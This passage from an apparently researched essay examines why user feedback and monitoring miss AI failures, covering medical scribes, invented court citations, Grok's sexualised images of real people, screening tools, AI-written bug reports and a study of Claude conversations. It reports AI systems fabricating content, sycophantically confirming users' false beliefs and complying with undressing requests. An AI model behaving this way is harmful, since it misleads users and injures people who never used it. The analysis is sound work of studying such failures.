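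Potts and Sudhof argue that their grader can reliably detect failures because it is far more capable than the models that wrote the original answers. This is reasonable for GPT-3.5, but it doesn't apply to the rerun, where Opus 4.6 graded its own answers and those of its peers. If the grader makes the same factual error as the model it is grading, it will count the answer as a success. The true failure rate of the newer models could therefore be higher than reported.

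Both researchers work at the company Bigspin AI (Potts is also at Stanford) and recommend their archetypes to product developers as a monitoring tool, so they have some interest in the problem looking large. They have released their data and code, which lets others check the labels.

Even allowing for these objections, users gave no sign of noticing about half of the failures in conversations where they kept talking and could have objected. That is still a large loss at the first step of detection. Short conversations add to it because they give the developer no feedback, whether or not the users noticed a failure.

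The same researchers' comparison of skilled and unskilled users needs a similar correction. An AI model judged each user's skill from the conversation, rating users higher for repeated refinement and lower for passive acceptance. Nearly the same behaviours determine whether a failure is visible, so some of the gap between the groups comes from the method. But the failure rates Potts and Sudhof report still show how complaints can mislead. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of conversations, partly because they attempted harder tasks, compared with 24% for the least skilled.

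The most skilled users had about 378 visible failures per 1,000 conversations, and the least skilled had about 29. A developer counting complaints would think the most skilled users had 13 times as many problems as the least skilled, when they had fewer than three times as many. Purely invisible failures were more common among the least skilled users, at about 205 per 1,000 conversations, compared with 141 among the most skilled.

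### What a fall in complaints shows

If the 12% visible share from the main study also applied to the failure rates in the rerun, about 50 of the old models' 417 failures per 1,000 conversations would be visible, compared with 12 for a newer model with 100 failures. Complaints and failures would both fall by about three quarters, so the developer would be right to conclude that the product had improved. But the 12 complaints would not reveal the other 88 failures.

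Even the conclusion about improvement assumes that the visible share of failures stays the same. If that share halved to 6%, the newer model's 100 failures would produce only six complaints, and the improvement would look larger than it was. If it dropped from 12% to about 3%, complaints could fall from 50 to 12 with no reduction in failures.

The share of failures that users miss is likely to change over time. It may rise because developers fix conspicuous faults first, since those are the ones they hear about, and because users check less as they come to trust a product, though users may also become more skilled and object more often. Complaints alone can't show which effect is larger, so the developer needs a separate estimate of how many failures users miss. Log analysis is one possible source.

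### When software reports success

AI agents act over many steps, often with nobody watching, so they depend more on automatic monitoring. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. A loud failure produces a signal in standard monitoring, such as an error code or a crash. A silent failure returns the normal success code and passes every health check, but the content is wrong.

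Pandey and Singh's catalogue covers the software that routes requests between applications and AI providers, and contains only five failures, two of them silent. In one, two requests from the same conversation arrived at the same time, and the second overwrote what the first had added to the history, so part of the conversation disappeared. The model answered a little less coherently, as models sometimes do anyway, and every request was reported as successful. Pandey and Singh found the bug only because they were testing whether the model kept its persona over a long conversation.

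Users may easily notice a failure that monitoring misses. If a daily summary never arrives, the person waiting for it will notice even when every check passes. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, but her definition includes failures revealed by user complaints. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much user feedback misses. It also excludes incidents that never became public.

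A system built on a language model can fail without its monitoring detecting the failure or its user noticing it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The assistant carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as searching his notes for ideas and sending him a digest. In every incident, the system failed while its automatic indicators stayed normal.

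One incident began when a malformed character in text collected from the web caused a request to a language model to fail with an error message. A logging mistake then put that message where the next step expected a summary of the notes. The next model, which was supposed to find themes in its input, received error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). There was no crisis, but the assistant delivered the analysis as a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible", because an error that should have stopped the process instead produced a report that seemed worth reading. The most important fix was a single instruction that sent error messages elsewhere.

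Three other incidents followed the same pattern. The assistant announced a software release that had not happened, told Wu to change his computer's security settings in reply to an unrelated question, and presented leftover headings as a weekly review. These four were a minority of the 22 incidents, and the largest group, with eight, came from missed operational steps and faulty diagnostic tools. In the longest of these, a backup failed for 60 days, partly because the operating system was also blocking the tools that Wu used to investigate. The tools returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty results as normal.

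The system had 4,286 automated tests, yet the engineer who had built it found about 70% of the failures by reading its output. He set aside half an hour a week for this and knew what a digest should contain, so his results are weak evidence that ordinary users would notice such failures. A subscriber would have had little reason to doubt the platform crisis, and might have passed the news on.

The case study covers one system with an unusually attentive owner, who classified the incidents himself with the help of an AI model that also drafted the paper, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to other products. It also leaves out any failure that nobody had found by the end, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may exceed 60 days. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that his existing checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance, although checks added afterwards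 at least partly guard against a repeat of 13.

### Medical notes

AI scribes, which use language models to write medical notes, meet most of these conditions. The scribe drafts a note from the audio of a consultation, and the doctor should then correct and sign it. A busy doctor may miss an error in a draft that reads well, and the error may matter only when another clinician relies on the note months later.

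*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of the drafts. The doctors found that 18% of the graded drafts left out something they would have included and 11.5% contained something that nobody had discussed. In 5.3%, they found an error that they thought posed a serious risk to the patient if left uncorrected. One draft incorrectly recorded a patient as having diabetes, and another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

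The doctors noticed these errors, but they had agreed to look for them. In normal use, edits are the only record of a doctor's attention. Of the 960 notes for which the supplier could provide editing data, 14.9% were unedited. If the same share of all 7,545 notes went unedited, and those contained serious errors at the same 5.3% rate, about 60 notes would have entered the medical record with a serious error. This estimate is rough. Doctors probably left the better drafts alone, which would make the true number lower, but they may also have edited some notes and missed the serious error, which would make it higher. The study graded drafts, so it can't show how many errors remained after signing.

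Omissions are especially hard to catch because every sentence on the page can be correct. The doctor has to remember what is missing. In the pilot, the graders usually did so within hours of seeing the patient, but the next clinician to open the file has no memory of the visit.

Small error rates also add up over a whole note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They judged 1.47% to be hallucinations, meaning sentences with no basis in the source, and considered 44% of those significant for the patient's care. If errors fell independently, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination and an 18% chance of containing a significant one. These are not estimates for any product on sale, because real errors tend to cluster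 and the study included a range of experimental set-ups.

A buyer who tests the products can find errors that doctors have not reported. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the province's approval of 20 suppliers of AI scribes. Evaluators had found inaccuracies in the notes from most of them during procurement. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), nine of the 20 systems made up information or suggested treatment steps that were not in the simulated consultation, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. These figures are counts of systems that made a mistake in testing, so they don't show how likely a mistake is in any one note. The evaluators could check the notes against a script, which a doctor at the end of a full clinic doesn't have.

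Satisfaction measures are unlikely to reveal these errors. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, found no change in patient satisfaction while doctors used a scribe that occasionally invented or omitted details. Patients were rating the visit, and most had no reason to think about the note. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, reports that AI-written notes score well for organisation and thoroughness, and that reviewers often prefer them. These merits also make a false sentence in a note easier to trust.

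### Invented court citations

In court, by contrast, a lawyer's opponent has a reason to check the lawyer's work. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most such decisions since then have involved people representing themselves, who often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer.

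These users seem to have noticed nothing wrong, since they filed the documents. The errors came out because a citation refers to a public record, and anyone can check in minutes whether it exists. The other side gains by checking, and the judge may check too.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. The database had 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

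The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth with more than five weeks to go. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and thinks there have not been that many cases, all things considered. But some of the fall may be due to a delay in counting. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the count at the end of December was only 712, so he appears to have found more than 200 older cases since then. The figures for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

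Opposing lawyers also miss some fake citations. In June, the ABA Journal reported that courts had begun to admonish lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in their opponents' filings (quoted in Currier, 2026).

The check works best on the crudest errors. An opponent can discover that a case doesn't exist just by searching for it, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in place. Of the 50 latest cases in an early May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 42 involved invented material, usually a case that did not exist. Only one was listed solely for misrepresenting a real case. Perhaps AI seldom misrepresents a real case without also inventing something, but misrepresentation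 also takes the longest to find. If better models stop inventing cases but continue to misread real ones, the number of recorded errors will fall faster than the actual number.

Even when a court catches an error, the developer may not learn much from it. The entries for those 50 cases name an AI product in only four, and one of the four lists "Claude or ChatGPT". In most of the others, the court inferred the use of AI from the filing itself, which doesn't show whose model was at fault.

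## Harms to people who are not the user

A lawyer who receives a brief full of cases invented by somebody else's chatbot can look up the citations and complain to a judge. Most non-users are much less able to discover or report the harm. A job applicant may not know that software read the application, and a woman whose neighbour makes a fake nude of her may never learn that the picture exists.

### When a rating points the wrong way

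Applicants can't rate the tenant-screening tool that assesses them, and the landlord who can rate it may be happy with a tool that treats them unfairly. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister may be delighted to hear that they are in the right, and the sister can't give feedback on an answer she will never see.

In such cases the rating is misleading. Suppose an image editor handles 1,000 requests, and 100 of them ask it to undress somebody in a photograph. Users approve of 80% of the ordinary results and 95% of the undressed images, so overall approval is 81.5%. The developer then makes the editor refuse those 100 requests, and users approve of only 10% of the refusals. Overall approval falls to 73%, so the safer version would do much worse in an A/B test.

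A developer can avoid these harms by banning some outputs regardless of what users think of them. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin), reports that the biggest AI companies have typically set strict limits on making or editing images, to prevent sexual images of children and fakes of celebrities. But this approach requires the developer to anticipate the harm and to keep the rule even when it loses users as a result.

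### People in the pictures

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's company, which also owned the social network X. In December 2025, xAI built its image editing into X, so anyone with an account could reply to a stranger's photograph, ask Grok to alter it, and have Grok post the result publicly. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress people surged.

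*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 65% as sexualised. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000 for the whole period. With 101 cases, chance alone could move that estimate by about a fifth in either direction.

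These figures count images rather than victims. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not look at the prompts, so its total includes images of people who don't exist. Even so, the number of real people affected must have been very large.

Meanwhile, the figures that a product team watches were excellent. On January 6, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December, though some of that increase was probably curiosity, since Grok was widely in the news. Musk had also spent months promoting "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot. It does not capture harm to a woman who appears in an image someone else made.

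xAI did not lack warnings. Siddiqui and colleagues spoke to a worker on the image generator who had often seen requests to undress people since spring 2025, and who estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June 2025 a post on X about the problem drew more than 27 million views. X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal images, and had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. For most of that year xAI's own safety team had two or three people. X's existing filter for child abuse material was little help, because it compared pictures with a database of known illegal images, and a newly generated picture isn't in any database.

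So the process failed mainly at the last step, when the company had to act. Grok is therefore rather weak evidence that harms to outsiders go unseen, and better evidence that a company can be slow to act on them while its users are happy.

X first responded officially on January 3. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X threatened users who prompted Grok for illegal images and announced no change to Grok. On January 8, X limited image creation to paying users. On January 14, it said Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. This announcement came two weeks after the surge began and about seven months after the post with 27 million views.

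Even then the correction was partial. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the separate Grok app and website still made sexual content in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform.

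X has a button for reporting posts, and people depicted in them could use it. One of them, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of a website for Muslim women, sued xAI and X in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), her complaint alleges that when she reported sexualised images of herself, X at first hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. No court has ruled on this. If the allegation is true, reporting the images hid them from the person most likely to complain again.

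### People judged by a system

When an organisation uses software to make decisions about people, the organisation is the user. Michigan's unemployment agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013, partly to catch benefit fraud. Unlike the learning systems behind chatbots, MiDAS applied fixed rules, but the people affected by its decisions were likewise not its users.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. Where the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking once the benefits ended. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, it recorded fraud. The software created some of the differences itself, because it could spread a worker's pay evenly over a quarter. Somebody who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits could therefore appear to have earned wages while claiming.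 The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system looked like a success to the agency using it. Charette (2018), in IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reported that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold. That increase alone doesn't show whether the system was finding fraud that its predecessor missed or accusing innocent people.

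Lawyers who represented claimants worked out what was happening, and a group of them sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone late that summer, nearly two years after the launch. It later reviewed 22,427 of those decisions and found that 93% were wrong. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that victims could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

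These people eventually knew that something had happened to them, because the state took their money. When a system rejects a job applicant, the applicant gets a polite email or no reply, and may not realize that anything went wrong.

### The selective labels problem

Rejecting someone also prevents anyone from collecting the evidence that would show whether the rejection was a mistake. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their main example is bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the court later learns whether the released defendants came back. Nobody can learn what a jailed defendant would have done if free, so the "label", the outcome needed to check the decision, exists only for released defendants. Released defendants are not a fair substitute for jailed ones with similar files, because the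 judge may have seen something in court that the files leave out.

The same thing happens in hiring. Suppose 400 people apply to a call centre, and 100 of them would do the job well. A screening tool passes 80 applicants and the employer hires them all.

| | Would do well | Would do badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rejected | 30 | 290 | 320 |

The tool has wrongly rejected 30 of the 100 qualified applicants. The employer knows how many applicants it rejected, but not that 30 of them were qualified and 290 were not. It does know that 70 of its 80 new employees, or 87.5%, work out. If the figure was 75% last year, when managers read the applications themselves, the tool looks like a clear improvement. It is also faster and cheaper, and both the managers and the new staff are pleased.

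Studying the 80 employees more closely won't show how many qualified applicants the tool missed. If only 75 applicants had been qualified and the tool had missed five of them, the first row would be the same.

The errors may also mostly affect one group. Suppose 35 of the 100 qualified applicants have a career gap, and the tool rejects 28 of them but only two of the other 65. The employer sees seven employees with career gaps, all doing well, and has no reason to suspect a problem. If the developer trains the next version of the tool on the people hired, that version will have only seven examples of successful employees with career gaps to correct the mistake.

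Feedback then makes matters worse, because managers will complain only about the other kind of error, the ten bad hires. Suppose the employer responds by raising the pass mark and, from the same pool of applicants, hires 60 people, of whom 57 do well. Its success rate goes up to 95%, but the number of qualified people it turns away rises from 30 to 43.

Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a partial solution, which they call contraction. Some judges are more lenient than others, and if a court assigns cases at random, all of them see much the same mix of defendants. If one judge releases 90% of defendants, an algorithm can select the riskiest of those to jail until only 70% of the original group remain free. Researchers know how everyone in that 70% behaved, so they can compare the result with the record of a stricter judge who releases 70%, without guessing at missing outcomes.

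Contraction requires decision-makers with different standards. A dozen hiring managers will differ without anyone planning it, since one of them will be more lenient about career gaps. Putting every application through one tool with one pass mark can remove the variation that would have exposed errors.

The employer could create that variation by giving a random tenth of the rejected applicants, 32 people, a proper interview or a trial. On average, three of them would be qualified, which would suggest about 30 among all the rejected applicants. The chance that none of the 32 would be qualified is roughly 4%. The test isn't expensive, but the employer already has 70 good employees and no complaints, so it has little reason to run it.

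### People who receive the output

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions and has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project used to pay a bounty to people who found security flaws in it. During 2025, people used AI to write a growing number of reports about flaws that did not exist, and a maintainer had to read and test each one before dismissing it.

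The person who sent such a report was probably pleased with it, since it looked professional and might earn money. The AI's developer could see a satisfied user, but the work of disproving the report fell to a maintainer who was not in the conversation. If, plausibly, a report takes ten minutes to generate and three hours to disprove, then 20 false reports take their senders about three hours in total and the project 60.

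Stenberg tried several measures, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming some of them in public helped a little. The project closed the bounty on February 1, 2026.

The harm then shifted from false reports to the volume of reports. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that false reports had stopped being a problem by March. Almost every report still involved AI, but most were now very good. The share that described a real vulnerability had returned to its 2024 level of around 15 or 16%, and many of the others identified a lesser bug. But there were about twice as many reports as in 2025. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and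 the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

By May 2026 the curl project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. On one day that month, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, counted 18, as many as would have arrived in two months two years earlier. Someone has to confirm each real flaw, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared and draft a public advisory. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg reported that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time, and that he was worried about his teammates.

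The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In a post collected in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly their best decision in a long while. He could not yet tell whether attackers had gained anything from the pause. The project was preparing to fix 22 vulnerabilities in its October release. One of them was only the third it had rated high severity since 2021.

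That flaw shows that the flood of reports has real benefits. Everyone who uses curl is safer when someone finds and fixes a vulnerability in it, and the total benefit may well outweigh the burden. But that burden falls on a handful of people, and no one in particular is responsible for paying them. Stenberg noted that no company signed up for a support contract before the July pause, although paying customers would have kept their support.

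The accuracy of the reports and their number both fit the idea that developers fix what their users dislike. A false report wastes the maintainer's time and earns its sender nothing, so both want accurate reports, and newer AI models produce them. But each sender wants only one report read and doesn't have to deal with the whole queue, so no sender will mark an answer down because it was the eighteenth that day. Senders also rarely say which AI tool they used, so Stenberg could hardly know which developer to tell.

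### The press, the courts and the regulators

Defenders of learning from deployment can fairly say that people outside the companies found all three of these harms without a feedback button, and that changes followed in each case. Journalists and campaigners counted Grok's images within weeks, lawyers exposed MiDAS, and Stenberg wrote about his own problem until much of the software world knew about it.

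Courts can also require a company to prove that its safeguards work. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, reports that Offlimits, a Dutch centre that combats online sexual abuse, went to court because it had concluded that regulators were too slow. xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for the actions of malicious users, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). Offlimits produced screenshots that showed Grok still making sexualised pictures from photographs of real people after the new safeguards were introduced. On March 26 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X and xAI had failed to demonstrate that their measures worked, and nobody had to prove how many victims there were. The order forbids the companies to generate images that undress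 Dutch residents without consent and carries a penalty of €100,000 a day, according to Golunova (2026) in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*.

Regulators were slower. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, opened its investigation of X on January 12, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in October. The European Commission's investigation was still pending in December. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service every year, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

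New laws may shorten the wait next time. An EU ban on tools that digitally undress people took effect on December 2, 2026, although Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, asks who will enforce it. Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's images in November, and both cases are unresolved (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

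The press, the courts and regulators together also detect fewer harms than one might expect, because they tend to notice the same ones. Ofcom says it opened its case after "widespread reports" about Grok, and the Dutch lawsuit followed the same outcry. If each of the three had an independent 50% chance of detecting a harm, at least one would detect it 87.5% of the time. But if the courts and regulators look only where the press has already found something, the chance stays at 50%.

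Ofcom's investigation also found a fault unrelated to the reports about Grok. While using its legal powers to demand information from X, Ofcom discovered that some accounts without a completed age check could still reach pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed this at once. A regulator that can inspect a company's systems can therefore find faults that no journalist has written about, provided it has a reason to investigate and the law covers the product. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service over illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes in a private exchange. Outside researchers have no such powers. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh says that X blocked work by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, on the wider problem of such images.

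In the three cases that came to light, the victims knew that something had happened to them and could show somebody an example. In two of the cases, they also had a legal claim. Other harms to non-users lack some or all of these features.

| Harm | Does the victim know? | Is there an example to show? | Is there a legal claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised image posted in public | Usually | Yes | In many places |
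| The same image made in a private app | Rarely | Only if it leaks | In some places, but nobody to bring it |
| False accusation of benefit fraud | Yes, once the money goes | Yes, a letter and a debt | Yes |
| Flood of reports to a volunteer | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Wrongful rejection by a screening tool | Knows the result, not the reason | No | Only if a pattern emerges |
| Slightly worse information for everyone | No | No | No |

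Stenberg had no obvious legal claim, but he had a widely read blog and a thirty-year reputation among programmers. The maintainer of an obscure library gets the same kind of messages but has no such audience. Organisations are better placed than either, since a company that AI agents break into, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, has logs, engineers and lawyers.

Applicants can occasionally supply the missing evidence themselves. In 2020 a woman applied to teach English online for a company called iTutorGroup and was immediately rejected. She submitted essentially the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, alleging that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had rejected more than 200 qualified people. The company denied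 wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023. She could detect the problem because the software followed a crude rule about a single fact, so changing that fact reversed the result. Changing one fact may not reverse the result of a tool that combines hundreds of weak signals, and most rejected applicants don't apply twice to find out why.

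## Gradual changes in what users believe

Someone whose beliefs have shifted over months of talking to a chatbot may not notice the change, whereas a rejected job applicant at least knows about the rejection. A user who has come to hold a false belief thinks it is true, and may be grateful to the chatbot for it.

### Why users have nothing to report

A thumbs-down applies to one answer, or at most one conversation, but a belief can change a lot over many conversations without changing much in any one of them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of one to four) that their colleagues are plotting against them. They describe each new slight to a chatbot, and each sympathetic conversation multiplies those odds by 1.2. No conversation raises their estimate by more than five percentage points, but after 20 conversations they are about 91% sure. A reviewer who read any one of these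 conversations would find a kind answer that leaned slightly towards the user's view.

Users also don't complain about a false belief while they still hold it. A wrong figure in a budget eventually causes a shortfall, but a user may never find evidence against a false belief about what a sister-in-law secretly thinks. The people who emailed Altman in March 2025 about their conversations with ChatGPT were praising it. Even users who later change their minds may blame stress, a friend or something they read, because the chatbot was only one of many influences.

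A chatbot can also strengthen a false belief without making any errors. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people try to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Suppose the rule is "numbers going up", but someone guesses "even numbers going up" and a helpful assistant shows them 2, 4, 6, then 10, 12, 14, then 20, 22, 24. Every example obeys the true rule. But three randomly chosen sets would all be entirely even only about once in 512 tries, so a person who takes the examples for a random sample has good reason to become more confident in the wrong guess.

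*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that when a chatbot supplies evidence to suit the user, even someone who weighs evidence perfectly becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. The default replies of a popular chatbot had the same effect in an online experiment with a rule-discovery task. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models longer exchanges in which a user and an agreeable chatbot drive each other towards an extreme false belief. Forcing the chatbot to state only facts made these spirals less common but did not eliminate them, because a chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. The user then has no false statement to rate poorly.

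### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The main evidence from real use is in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to conversations with Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions go against those values.

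A transcript seldom shows what a user really values or does next, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation moves a user in one of these three directions. They compared this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and explains the illness. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor behaves.

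| Type of potential | What creates the risk | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI's answers could lead the user to false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions to the AI | The AI makes many decisions in several areas of the user's life |

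The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard, since a rating of "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe".

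Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two types were rarer, but each type appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% is 76,000 conversations a day.

The rate depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. In software development, which made up around 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. If many of an AI developer's users are programmers, an average over all conversations therefore makes the problem look small.

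Claude's most common error in these conversations was agreeing too readily; it rarely made things up. It did this most often about what another person thought or felt, which it could judge only from the user's account. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. In some severe cases, people believed that somebody was watching or following them, and Claude called ordinary coincidences a "smoking gun".

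### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation.

The researchers then looked for signs of actual harm. Where users had visibly adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-up ratings was again above average. It was well below average where users had made a judgment or taken an action that seemed to go against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then felt it didn't sound like them.

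A developer who reads only the conversations with a thumbs-down will therefore find plenty of regretted messages but relatively few false beliefs, even though the false beliefs seem to be more common. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs of a distorted action. Both figures are probably too low, because users don't always come back to say what happened.

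Part of this result follows from how the researchers identified the cases. They counted remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs that a user had adopted a belief, and a person who types that will probably also click the thumbs-up. Similarly, a person who expresses regret will probably click the thumbs-down. The comparison therefore can't show that false beliefs make users happier, or that these users would have disliked a more careful answer. It does show that a developer who treats approval as a sign of success will count some of these false beliefs as successes.

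The ratings matter more if they shape the next model through training. To test this, the researchers used a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each, and the researchers selected the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing the best of many answers approximates training but takes less compute, and choosing from more answers approximates stronger training.

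As Anthropic's preference model chose from more answers, going from one to 32, the share of disempowering answers neither rose nor fell substantially. Raw user ratings had suggested that the share might rise, so the model seems to have corrected for some of the bias in them. But it did not reliably choose better answers when they were available, so training on its scores alone would probably leave the problem about as common as before. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes gave different verdicts on answers that seemed equivalent, which could have hidden a weak preference in either direction.

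### What the Claude figures leave open

A conversation with disempowerment potential may not have harmed the user. Someone who asks Claude to write a break-up message may have made up their mind weeks ago and only want better wording. The study's method can't always distinguish that person from one who let Claude decide.

For privacy reasons, the researchers also looked at each conversation separately. The person in the earlier example, who becomes convinced of a plot over 20 conversations, might appear in the data as 20 unrelated mild cases. The study could therefore miss the slowest changes, even though it didn't rely on complaints.

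One of the study's more alarming findings is that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, sharply around June. The rise is hard to interpret because the people who rate conversations are self-selected. The June increase came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the share kept rising for months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. Users were also discussing more personal topics, but the share rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings.

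Better models could even have caused the rise by giving users less to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, 600 of them to complain about basic mistakes, and 20 of the others have disempowerment potential. If a better model reduces the complaints to 200, users rate only 600 conversations, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 2% to 3.3% although the number is still 20. Sharma and colleagues consider several of these explanations plausible and don't attribute the rise to any one of them.

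The December conversations are now a year old, and about 60% of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may do better or worse.

### Delusional spirals

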